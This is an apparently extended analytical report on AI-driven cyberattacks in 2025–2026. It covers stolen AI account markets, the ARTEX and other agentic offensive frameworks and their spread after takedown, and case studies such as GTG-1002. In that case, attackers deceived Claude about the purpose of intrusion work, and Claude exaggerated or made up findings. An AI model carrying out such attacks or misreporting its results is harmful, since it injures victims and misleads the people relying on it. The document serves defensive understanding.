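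People now buy and sell this access. Some thieves sell keys and logins to brokers, who supply resellers. The resellers replace each key when it stops working. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who openly advertise stolen AI logins and others who exploit free trials. Google found one espionage group using software that could pool accounts from several AI companies and share the cost.

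Demand has risen sharply. Average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to Mitchell's report on Google's September findings. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters to assume that all threat actors now use AI in some capacity, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Higher prices make stealing accounts more profitable but raise costs for attackers who buy them. In the earlier example of the small firm, a thief who runs the attack on someone else's account gains $100 on average instead of $50, while an attacker who buys a stolen account gains $100 minus the reseller's price.

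Sellers of AI services sometimes deceive their buyers. In February 2026, Google Cloud reported that underground services which claimed to have their own models were relying on commercial ones. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to its model Claude, secretly gave customers a different model and stole their login details to sell to other resellers.

A stolen account lets its buyer use a model but provides none of the previous user's findings, unless old conversations or files come with it. Access can still help spread a model's abilities through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Google has seen distillation campaigns against its models that sent more than 100 million prompts, some through stolen or fraudulent accounts. If someone copied a model's hacking ability this way and published the result with open weights, any attacker could use it.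 There is no public report of attackers doing that.

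## How did AI tools for security testing reach attackers?

Attackers downloaded these tools, which developers had published for penetration testers as open-source software that anyone can read, change and pass on. In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA defined agentic offensive frameworks as frameworks, driven by large language models, that use AI agents to automate stages of "offensive cyber activities". It gave ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as examples. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for organisations facing such attacks, had used the term a month earlier.

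The user gives the framework a goal in ordinary language, and the framework then plans, acts and revises its plan as it goes. It uses existing security tools and usually runs several agents at once, each with its own speciality.

ARTEX does not contain a language model. Its user connects one, either a model from an AI company or an open-weight model. A copy downloaded months earlier can become more capable without any change to its code if the user connects a newer model.

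### ARTEX from July to December 2026

According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a pseudonymous developer who writes in Chinese released ARTEX in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August. The two dates may be only days apart, because the FBI says that ARTEX collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, within ten weeks, and the developer withdrew it ten weeks after 30 July.

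Attackers took up ARTEX within weeks of its release, by August at the latest, and by the autumn both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. The Hacker News had already reported in September 2025 that threat actors were "weaponizing" another framework, HexStrike.

On 8 October, the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) quotes the statement the developer left behind, in which they denied any link with the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer had meant ARTEX for authorised tests within agreed limits, and planned to stop updating it and keep the code private. Someone else put an English translation on GitHub the same day.

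The FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX on 13 November, 36 days after the removal. It warned that the framework was still spreading through copies, translated versions, archives and a commercial edition. CISA issued an alert about the whole class of tools on 30 November. On 5 December, the FBI published a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks.

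Security specialists disagreed about whether the government had acted quickly enough. In Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos welcomed CISA's alert but said, "I think we're late". He wanted the government to warn a fourth company as soon as it saw the same attack at three others. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security thought the government was doing exactly what it should, and compared its role to a weather station's.

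Officials gave few details about the attacks. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies had been affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The FBI's December warning did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

### How many copies were running?

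ARTEX users control the framework through a console, a web page that runs on their own server. Some users leave the page visible to the internet, where automated scans can find it. All versions of the console share a feature that makes them easy to recognise, even if translated or renamed.

Researchers used this to count the consoles that appeared in scans between 1 June and 24 November 2026. They found 8,427, of which 7,596, or nine in ten, first appeared after the developer had removed ARTEX from GitHub. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives these figures and links to the security company Intezer.

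ARTEX was already spreading much faster before the removal than it had in the summer. In August, fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week. If July was no busier, nearly 750 of the other 831 consoles must have appeared between the start of September and the removal, or about 140 a week. After the removal, the rate rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

These figures count internet addresses, so a console that moves to a new server counts twice. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and someone who changed addresses that often would have been counted about six times between the removal and the end of the data. But scans cannot detect consoles on private networks or behind firewalls, and the FBI thinks these would raise the total considerably.

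Other counts from November are lower. The FBI cited more than 1,600 exposed consoles, a figure that Greig traces to the security company Censys. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported over 1,400. The counts differ in date and method. Intezer's total of 8,427 covers almost six months and includes many consoles that have since gone offline; about 4,200 were online in the last week of the data.

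These figures don't show how many attackers use ARTEX, because many consoles belong to researchers who want to study it or to penetration testers who have permission to use it. Some of the rest may belong to curious people who never attacked anything. TechRadar reported that at least a tenth of the consoles in its story were in use alongside other malicious tools. That is at best a rough hint of the share of attackers, not a minimum, because the same story links many of the consoles to "offensive security tooling", which testers also use.

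Of the consoles whose language the researchers could identify, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. This is weak evidence of who ran them, because operators could have installed either the Chinese original or the translation, whatever language they spoke.

### Did removing ARTEX make any difference?

The Hacker News wrote that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened". The count confirms that ARTEX kept spreading after the removal, but publicity rose at the same time, so the count is not evidence that the removal made it spread faster.

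Before October, few people outside the security industry had reason to know about ARTEX. Microsoft linked it to a Chinese state-aligned group on 21 October, Google published its guide on 30 October, and the FBI's alert brought more press coverage. Each report showed potential attackers that the tool worked and gave defenders a reason to install a copy and study it, so the share of harmless consoles may have risen along with the total number.

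Activity on GitHub fits this explanation. By 24 November, users had made more than 6,900 forks of the English translation. A fork is a user's own copy of a project, and making one does not mean that the user ran the software. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, a new fork appeared about every two minutes, a rate that would add around 720 in a day, more than a tenth of the total.

The removal may even have slowed ARTEX's spread. The number of new consoles was already climbing steeply in September, and without the removal it might have passed 1,300 a week. To find out, researchers would need to compare ARTEX with a similar framework that got as much attention but stayed online, and there is no obvious one.

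A second removal went much the same way. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI (CISA's "Cyber Strike AI") in late September and withdrew the open-source version about two months later because attackers were abusing it. By then the project had over 1,300 forks. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) found that independent copies were still available after the company had removed its own. The project's front page had carried a notice to use the software only on systems the user owned or had permission to test, but attackers abused it anyway.

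In both cases, the owner of the project took down the original but had no control over the copies. Several people went on distributing ARTEX, and Cox asked them about requests to take it down. One refusal became the headline of the resulting newsletter, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026). If fifty people offer the same file, removing every copy could make it much harder to find, but removing one would change very little, so none of them has much reason to go first.

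Removing the original may still have affected the quality of the copies. ARTEX's developer stopped updating the public version, so users now depend on whoever maintains their copy. Some copies will fall behind as the software around them changes. Others may improve, and the translation made ARTEX easier to use for more people. A developer can do far more to limit misuse before publishing a tool than ten weeks afterwards.

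### Copies that endanger their users

When the original release of a tool is no longer available, people have to get copies from strangers. In November, The Hacker News reported on a "backdoored" Docker image of ARTEX. A Docker image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and a backdoor gives whoever added it hidden access to the computers of people who install the image. When ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI, it similarly warned users to question the safety and reliability of any copies they found.

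Some of the people who install tampered copies will be criminals, but the harm can spread to others. A penetration tester who installs one also puts clients at risk, because the tester's computer may hold clients' passwords and a list of their security weaknesses. Criminals can also pass on stolen data without meaning to. If a gang keeps a hospital's login details in a tampered copy, whoever tampered with it can break into the hospital's systems too.

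Even an untampered copy of ARTEX can be dangerous to use. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams found ways for a system under attack by ARTEX to run its own code in the part of the tool that holds login details. A tester who tries ARTEX on a hostile or already compromised system could therefore lose control of those details. The developer has stopped updating the public version, so a fix would have to reach thousands of separate copies, and nobody is responsible for all of them.

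### The case for publishing

Penetration testers need tools that behave like real attackers. If criminals use agents and testers do not, a test will miss much of what a criminal would find. The FBI makes a similar argument in its December warning. It points out that organisations usually test their systems only occasionally, and that the tests measure resistance to attackers who work at human speed. It recommends automated testing, which could find a route through a network before an automated attacker does. The FBI does not recommend ARTEX or any other specific tool, and a firm could follow its advice with commercial software. But the advice makes it difficult to argue that nobody should build such tools.

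Publication also lets outside researchers study how a framework behaves, teach defenders to recognise it and warn users about its faults, as the two security teams did. A developer could instead give the code to selected researchers under an agreement, but that would exclude people the developer has never heard of, who sometimes find what the selected experts miss. However, outside scrutiny did not prevent the misuse of ARTEX, which began within weeks.

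The third argument is about fairness. Large companies and intelligence services can buy expensive tests or build their own tools. A small firm cannot, so a free framework may be its only way to see itself as an attacker would. If developers kept these tools private, small organisations might lose far more than rich ones.

This argument holds only if a small organisation has somebody to run the tool. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody watching for alerts overnight. Thomas described the person at a small water utility who gets a warning at 2 a.m. and has to work out what can be disconnected without cutting off the water. Another free program that lists problems would not help these people much. Both asked for shared round-the-clock monitoring and regional teams to help in emergencies.

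### The case against

Attackers can use a new framework the day they download it, while defenders need time for checks and repairs. For illustration, suppose that 1,000 small firms have a weakness that a new framework can find. If 50 of them run it and make the repairs in the first month, the other 950 are still exposed to anyone else who has downloaded it.

If one company looked after the computers of all 1,000 firms, it could run the framework for each client and repair the weakness everywhere, perhaps within days. Small firms are therefore more likely to benefit from a published framework if they share a competent supplier. But a shared supplier also attracts attackers, who may reach many firms by breaking into it.

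Publication probably matters least to the strongest attackers, who can build their own tools. Google has reported that a Chinese state group was developing an automated attack tool for espionage, according to Greig. Publication matters more to people who could use a framework but could not build one. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that misuse of these testing tools lowers the skill an attacker needs and speeds up intrusions.

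The dispute is therefore mainly about small attackers and small defenders, since the large ones on both sides have other options. Small attackers are likely to gain more at first because they can act immediately, but small defenders may catch up if their suppliers use the same tools on their behalf. The ARTEX case fits the prediction that small attackers gain first, but it is too recent to show whether small defenders will catch up.

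Developers can reasonably reply that any single release added little because other frameworks already existed. Holding ARTEX back, for example, would not have removed the other four that CISA named. But every developer after the first few could say the same, and a new release can add a great deal if it is easier to use or reaches people who read a different language.

### Vetted access, delays and hosting rules

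A developer can offer vetted access as a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The developer checks who users are and what they want to test before letting them in. This works best if the software runs on the developer's own servers. Users then never receive the code, and the developer can see what they do, ask for proof that they own the target and close the account of anyone who attacks somebody else's system.

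If users install the software themselves, the developer loses most of that control, and one leaked copy can give unvetted people access. EternalBlue leaked from an intelligence agency, so a small software company should not assume it can protect its tools better. Criminals could also steal an approved tester's account, as they already do with accounts for AI models. Someone also has to decide who qualifies, and a student or a self-taught researcher in a poor country might be rejected where a well-known consultancy would pass easily.

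The FBI lists the commercial edition of ARTEX among the reasons threat actors can still get the tool. Making the code private does not help much if the developer will sell the program to anyone who pays, without vetting buyers.

Delayed release gives defenders a head start. This makes sense for an exploit that uses one vulnerability, because the developer can wait until a patch exists and most people have installed it. The developer of a framework has no similar point to wait for, because the framework searches for whatever weaknesses a system has, and new ones will keep appearing.

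A delay still helps defenders who can act during it. Two weeks might be enough for a large software company to run the framework on its products and fix the worst faults. Many smaller firms are slow even to install updates and would barely have started by then. A developer also has to keep reassessing the danger, because a framework that seems harmless with one year's models may be much more capable with the next year's.

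Under hosting rules, a code-sharing website could require developers of attack software to identify themselves, or remove a project and all its forks when there is good evidence of abuse. Neither removal in the autumn of 2026 tested this, because ThreatBook and the developer of ARTEX each removed only their own project, not other people's copies. A host that removed every copy on its site would probably achieve more. Determined attackers would look elsewhere, but casual ones might give up, and people who were not looking for the tool would no longer come across it on a large site.

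It is hard to write a rule for which tools a host should ban. If a host banned all software that can automate an attack, it would have to remove much of the software defenders use, including Metasploit. A ban on only software whose developers intend harm would have allowed ARTEX, since its developer said it was for authorised tests. A rule based on actual abuse is fairer to developers, but it takes effect only after attackers have started using the tool. By then there may be thousands of copies, so the host would have to act within days, including against renamed and translated versions.

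## What happened in the best-documented attacks?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two security companies, NorForge and CrowdStrike, have described six cases in enough detail to compare them.

| Case | Disclosed by | What the attackers tried | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, November 2025 | About 30 organisations | A "handful" of break-ins |
| Six-hour credential theft | Google, September 2026 | Mass theft of login details | Thousands of login details stolen |
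| Website campaign | NorForge, October 2026 | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 companies breached |
| ConnectWise compromise | Microsoft, October 2026 | Sign-ins at over 2,250 cloud tenants | Privileged access in several attacks in under three hours |
| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike, October 2026 | Over 200 organisations | Malware planted at nine |
| exploit_agent | Google, November 2026 | Mainly French websites | Data taken from victims |

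The companies counted different things, so the table doesn't show which attack was worst. A stolen password may be useless, while malware inside one foreign ministry could matter for years.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts and warning victims. Its evidence comes from the group's use of Claude, so the company could see what the attackers asked the model to do and what the model did, but not what the attackers did without it.

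The group attacked about thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins. If that means three to six, the attackers broke into roughly a tenth to a fifth of their targets.

Claude did most of the work at every stage of the intrusions, and Anthropic puts its share of the "tactical" work at 80–90%. Its agents explored several targets at once, found and exploited vulnerabilities, tested stolen login details and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. They also kept notes, which let the attackers resume a campaign days later.

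People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They also approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack, using stolen login details to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database before a person took five to twenty minutes to decide what to keep. In both examples, the person's share of the time was between 1% and 14%. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the effort across the whole campaign.

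These percentages are less precise than they look, because Anthropic inferred them from the speed, number and pattern of the requests. At busy times several requests came per second, faster than anyone can type, so the attackers had clearly automated the work. But speed alone isn't enough to tell whether Claude did 80% of it or 95%. The percentages also don't measure who was in control, since someone who spends ten minutes approving a break-in makes the most important decision while doing very little of the work.

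Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. Some of the login details it reported did not work, and some "critical" discoveries were public information. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers outside the company had doubts about the report as soon as it came out. Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no technical traces of the attack that other investigators could look for in their own records, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. He also said the attackers had invented nothing new. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group did not believe attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could.

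Beaumont's first objection still holds. The report names no victims, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of it. Anthropic largely agrees with his second point. It says the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source testing tools and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. Tentler's doubt was reasonable in 2025 but is harder to maintain after the 2026 cases, in which agents did similar work for several unrelated attackers.

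Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. That may be true, but GTG-1002 is poor evidence for it because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

### The six-hour credential theft

Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed this case on 8 September 2026. The evidence comes from investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the investigators traced the campaign to an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud system and was probably after money.

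The attacker used that system as a base to steal login details from other systems, and collected thousands in under six hours. This total does not show how many organisations lost login details, because one badly protected system can hold hundreds, or how many of the details still worked.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign that AI agents planned, built and ran. They searched for vulnerable systems, collected login details and fixed technical problems as they arose, without human intervention. The attacker supplied a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for the agents.

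The attacker had prepared those instructions in advance, so the six hours probably don't include all of the work. If writing and testing them took, say, two weeks, the first campaign took two weeks and six hours, but the next could reuse the instructions and take only six hours. Later victims would then have far less warning than the first.

The attacker, rather than the AI agents, seems to have broken into the cloud system. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker broke in to deploy the agents, which makes more sense because they were running on the system that the attacker had already entered. ITPro gives the same account further down its article, but its opening sentence credits the agents with the break-in.

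The word "autonomous" also needs care. The Hacker News used it in the headline *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), and it fairly describes how the agents ran the campaign once it had started. But SiliconANGLE reports that Google said in the same publication that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, so Google evidently did not think this case qualified. Google's John Hultquist was more concerned about speed, and expected criminals to favour attacks too fast for defenders to respond to.

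### The website campaign

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at NorForge, found this campaign through a control panel that the attacker had left open to the internet. The panel was part of Cairn, one of the frameworks that CISA later named, and is much like the ARTEX console. Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), published on 19 October, identifies more than 20 exposed panels that were probably in malicious use. Other exposed panels appeared to belong to legitimate penetration testers, who may have put their own clients at risk.

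Beginning on 25 September, the busiest attacker, who wrote in Chinese, used AI agents to try to break into more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Most of these figures come from Reuters, which saw Fagerland's report before publication. Claims Journal ran the Reuters story as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

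A successful break-in typically took the agents around 23 hours. A hundred break-ins done one at a time would take more than three months, and the agents finished in about three weeks, so they must have worked on several sites at once. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found a flaw in one. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had taken control of that system. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of what they did.

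The attacker gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, outlining which methods to prefer. After that, the attacker did almost nothing, according to Reuters. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, says that no additional work was required. But somebody still had to decide which shops to attack, and Fagerland's report describes how people using Cairn select targets and direct the agents.

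Fagerland estimated that the AI models, which appeared to be DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, had cost about $5,000 in total. That is the origin of the widely quoted $50 per break-in. It is an average over roughly 100 successes, not the price of any particular one, and it includes the cost of the failures. Each attempt cost only about $4:

$5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4.17

These figures are better for the attacker than the invented ones in the earlier small-firm example. An attempt there cost $50 and succeeded 5% of the time, so a target had to be worth $1,000 for the attack to break even. Here, the attacker would have covered the AI bill by making $50 from each company breached. The $5,000 leaves out servers, the attacker's time and the risk of arrest, but somebody else paid it if the attacker used stolen accounts.

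It is unclear whether the attacker made any money. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the agents had taken. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had dealt with the incident and had no sign that anyone had seen sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack had reached only a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a possible attack on a website that a supplier ran for it. It is true that over 100 companies were breached, but the attack may have been less serious than that suggests, because breaking into a company's support site is much less serious than breaking into its internal systems.

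The count rests mostly on Fagerland's work. Fortune, which published Forlini's article, took its figures from Reuters, and Reuters took them from Fagerland, so the three accounts do not confirm one another. Reuters did check some of the evidence independently by identifying victims from the attacker's Cairn activity and contacting them. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, but most of the others did not reply. Independent checks matter because a control panel shows what the agents reported, and agents can exaggerate their successes, as Claude did for GTG-1002.

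Among the other attackers using Cairn, one stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

### Two campaigns that used ARTEX

Microsoft disclosed the ConnectWise case on 21 October 2026 and attributed it to Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise sells software that IT service companies use to manage their clients' computers, which makes it an especially useful supplier for attackers to break into.

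According to The Hacker News, the group used ARTEX, and its agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants. A tenant is one organisation's private area in a shared cloud service. The agents also took over accounts that ConnectWise's software used to connect to its customers' systems. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access (powers like an administrator's) less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

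The figure of 2,250 tenants counts attempts, and an attempt to sign in can take a second. It is therefore much weaker evidence of the agents' abilities than the figure of 1,200 websites, where a single success took most of a day. The word "several" is the only indication of how often the group gained privileged access so quickly.

It is also uncertain how much of the speed came from AI, because trusted accounts at a supplier let attackers into customers' systems quickly without much hacking skill. The agents may have helped most by letting the group work on many customers at once. To separate the effect of AI from that of the trusted accounts, investigators would need to know how long the same group took to exploit a compromised supplier before it had ARTEX.

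The people behind the campaign presumably chose to attack through ConnectWise, since that was its central strategic decision. It is much less clear whether they also approved each move into a customer's systems, as GTG-1002's operators might have done. The reported times do not settle this, because three hours is plenty of time for a person to approve several steps.

CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another campaign in October, by a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine of them, or less than 5%. It may have entered other networks without planting anything, so the nine are best read as the serious intrusions that CrowdStrike could identify.

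Nine successes out of 200 might be a very good result for a spy, if not for a criminal, because foreign ministries are usually worth attacking even one at a time. With agents, a group can try many of them at once and then assign its best people to the few networks where the agents succeeded. CrowdStrike's finding fits this approach but does not show that Vapor Panda used it. The link between ARTEX and the campaign shows that the group used agents, but not whether an agent or a person planted the malware.

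CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's figures are still fairly trustworthy, because both companies routinely investigate intrusions and Microsoft runs one of the world's largest cloud services. But both also sell security products, and neither the number of targets nor the name of a tool shows how independently the agents worked.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it believed was a new level of automation. The evidence came from a server that attackers had used to prepare their operations and left exposed. It held a system that Google named exploit_agent, along with victims' data and scripts for other parts of an intrusion.

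The data pointed mainly to French websites in media, entertainment and education. It shows that the attackers had real victims, but is weaker evidence of the number of victims or the harm they suffered.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes an AI framework that continuously compared popular web software before and after each patch. The framework worked out which flaw the patch had removed, wrote an exploit for it and ran the exploit automatically. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than searching for zero-days, because the patch shows them where to look.

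People had to set up the system, connect it to AI models and supply the API keys, but nobody needed to read each patch or approve each exploit. One of the system's files contained a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". The author may have expected somebody else to run the system, although a coding assistant could have written the same comment for the system's only user.

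Google did not name a group or a state. The description of the attackers as "Russian-speaking" rests on comments in the code. This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive, since people can copy code with its comments or add misleading ones on purpose.

The main dispute is about how much of the attack ran without people. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, says there was no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". But he quotes Google as saying only that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no person involved. That covers finding a flaw and using it to get in, but not necessarily exploring the network afterwards, choosing what to steal or doing anything with the stolen data.

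The other scripts on the server could have handled some of those later steps. They included tools for exploring a network, guessing passwords, keeping access to a website and removing other attackers' access. But a person may have had to start them. The stolen data also doesn't show whether a person or software took it.

A system that runs unattended can produce exploits that fail. On 21 October, developers patched two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. The existence of exploit_agent likewise does not show that most of its exploits worked.

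### How autonomous have real attacks been?

Google claimed in its report that no person was involved between the patch and the exploit. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, the FBI warned that human attackers still direct the tools, according to The Hacker News' summary. Both statements can be true, because a person can direct an attack without taking part in the break-in. Whoever set up exploit_agent decided that it should turn patches into exploits, and the concentration of French victims suggests that somebody also decided where to use it.

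The two statements also concern different attacks. The FBI warned about campaigns against governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and much of its warning was about ARTEX. Google described a separate system whose known victims were mostly media, entertainment and education websites. The FBI's phrase "largely automated" could also include attacks with very little human involvement.

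The accounts conflict only if The Hacker News' wider statement that people "oversaw the runs" in the campaigns documented so far is taken literally. If overseeing means watching the agents and correcting them, exploit_agent, as Google describes it, is an exception. The website campaign may be another, since its operator seems to have done little after writing the instructions. The statement is the article's own wording, not a quotation from the FBI, so it is weak evidence that the agencies disagree with Google.

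The cases differ on the earlier test of what would happen if the person left the keyboard. GTG-1002's agents would have stopped at the next decision that needed approval. The agents in the six-hour case would probably have gone on collecting login details. In the website campaign, the agents would have worked through the remaining sites, and exploit_agent would have waited for the next patch and attacked again, at least until its keys stopped working. Too little is known about how Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda supervised their agents to say how long their campaigns would have continued.

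An agent that works independently at one stage of an attack may not do so at every stage. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes an agent that the security company Hunt.io found in July 2026, exploring a Thai government ministry's network from the inside by itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observed an attacker's agent at an earlier stage, trying to get into a network. It looked for vulnerabilities, downloaded published exploits and tried them on targets. Unlike exploit_agent, neither agent had to write an exploit from a patch.

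Several cases can each be called a "first" because the claims differ. Anthropic believed GTG-1002 was the first documented cyberattack that AI had largely carried out "without human intervention at scale". A year later, Google's claim was about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with no human involved. Both may be right. But describing a case as the first fully automated AI cyberattack means excluding the break-in at Hugging Face, where no attacker was directing OpenAI's agents.

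Many attackers still work alongside their agents. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (April 2026) described a large operation against many victims in which the operator used AI tools daily to help solve problems, coordinate the work and improve the system for collecting stolen data. The server held more than 13,000 files, so the attacker had operated at scale without handing everything over to AI. Riley also reports that attackers automated separate steps of their operations, using Cairn against an American aerospace organisation and a platform based on PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities.

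The way investigators find these attacks may make them look more autonomous than they are. The website campaign, exploit_agent, the Thai case, Unit 42's case and the Bissa operation all came to light because the attacker's files or controls were exposed. An exposed server can contain a detailed record of what the agents did, but it is much less likely to record a person reading the results on another computer, discussing targets with a client or negotiating the sale of stolen data. Attackers who supervise their agents more closely may also be less likely to leave a server exposed, in which case the most closely supervised attacks would be missing from the record.

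Exposure can also be a sign that nobody was paying attention. In Unit 42's case, the agent accidentally exposed its working files to the internet, and they stayed exposed long enough for researchers to find them. A careful person watching the agent would probably have noticed.

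## How common are these attacks, and are they new in kind?

There is no reliable worldwide count of cyberattacks run by AI agents. The closest thing is *AI Hacking Incidents*, Daniel Miessler's catalogue of published cases. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 cases, most of them from that year.

### Published cases

| Year | All cases | Cases in which AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
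| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The last column combines the 25 cases in which AI ran on its own with the 67 in which it worked semi-autonomously. The 2026 total was already 97 higher than the 2025 total, and this column accounts for 66 of that increase.

Miessler grades 146 cases "confirmed", meaning that an AI company, a victim, a government or the main investigator says attackers used AI and has evidence such as a recording or the attacker's prompts. The 110 "strong" cases rest on traces of AI use, and the 33 "suspected" cases have weaker evidence, such as a single second-hand report or an attacker's boast. A case can be confirmed even if the attack failed, as with an attempt to imitate the voice of the chief executive of LastPass, a password manager company.

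The catalogue also covers more than intrusions. Judging by their names, all five cases from 2023 and ten of the 27 from 2024 involve deepfakes, which are faked voices, pictures or videos. One is a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, which doesn't require anyone to break into a computer system. The catalogue is therefore a poor guide to the number of intrusions. Deepfakes probably don't explain the growth in the last column, though, because the catalogue lists all 15 as cases in which AI assisted a person.

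The number of published reports depends on how likely investigators are to find and report AI use, as well as on the number of attacks. If attacks double in a year and investigators also become twice as likely to look for AI and publish what they find, the number of reports quadruples. A single announcement can also raise the count for one month. The catalogue has five cases of state-backed groups using ChatGPT that all date from February 2024, but the groups are unlikely to have all started that month.

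Each operation counts once, so the campaign against more than 1,200 websites adds as much to the total as one failed phone call. The total also changes as Miessler finds new cases and corrects old ones. Miessler gave it as 286 in a newsletter on 18 November, although the website's data from the day before showed 289. The newsletter carries advertising, so Miessler benefits from interest in the subject, but less directly than a company that sells protection.

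The true number of attacks is almost certainly higher. Only 57 of the 289 known cases have two or more independent publishers. Since most have only one, many other attacks were probably never published.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is nearly three times the catalogue's total for all companies since 2023, even though it includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The number of accounts is not a count of attacks, since one attacker can open several accounts and some attackers never reach a victim. Even so, a catalogue of public cases must miss a great deal of this activity.

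Attacks that are easy to detect are also more likely to be recorded. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's view that current frameworks give up stealth for speed and leave traces that help defenders catch them. Google expects the tools to become stealthier, in which case the number of detected attacks could fall while the real number rises.

IBM, which sells security products and advice, gives a much higher estimate. Attackers used AI in one in four data breaches over the past year, according to its figures in Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). That was 56% more than in the previous year's figures, which implies an earlier share of about 16%. IBM counts deepfake impersonation as a use of AI, so the estimate does not mean that agents ran a quarter of all breaches. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI,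 so any such percentage is uncertain.

### Official statements

Switzerland has published the most precise official figures. The head of its National Cyber Security Centre said on 26 November that the country had confirmed five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water suppliers. Two of those three succeeded, with no reports of major disruption.

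Agents succeeded in four of the five cases, but in the website campaign they got into roughly one site in twelve. The five are probably not typical, because an organisation may never notice a failed attack and, if it does, has little reason to report it to the authorities. Two days before the interview, the Swiss agency had said that agents had succeeded in every case it knew of. It did not explain the change, but it may have heard about a failed attack in between.

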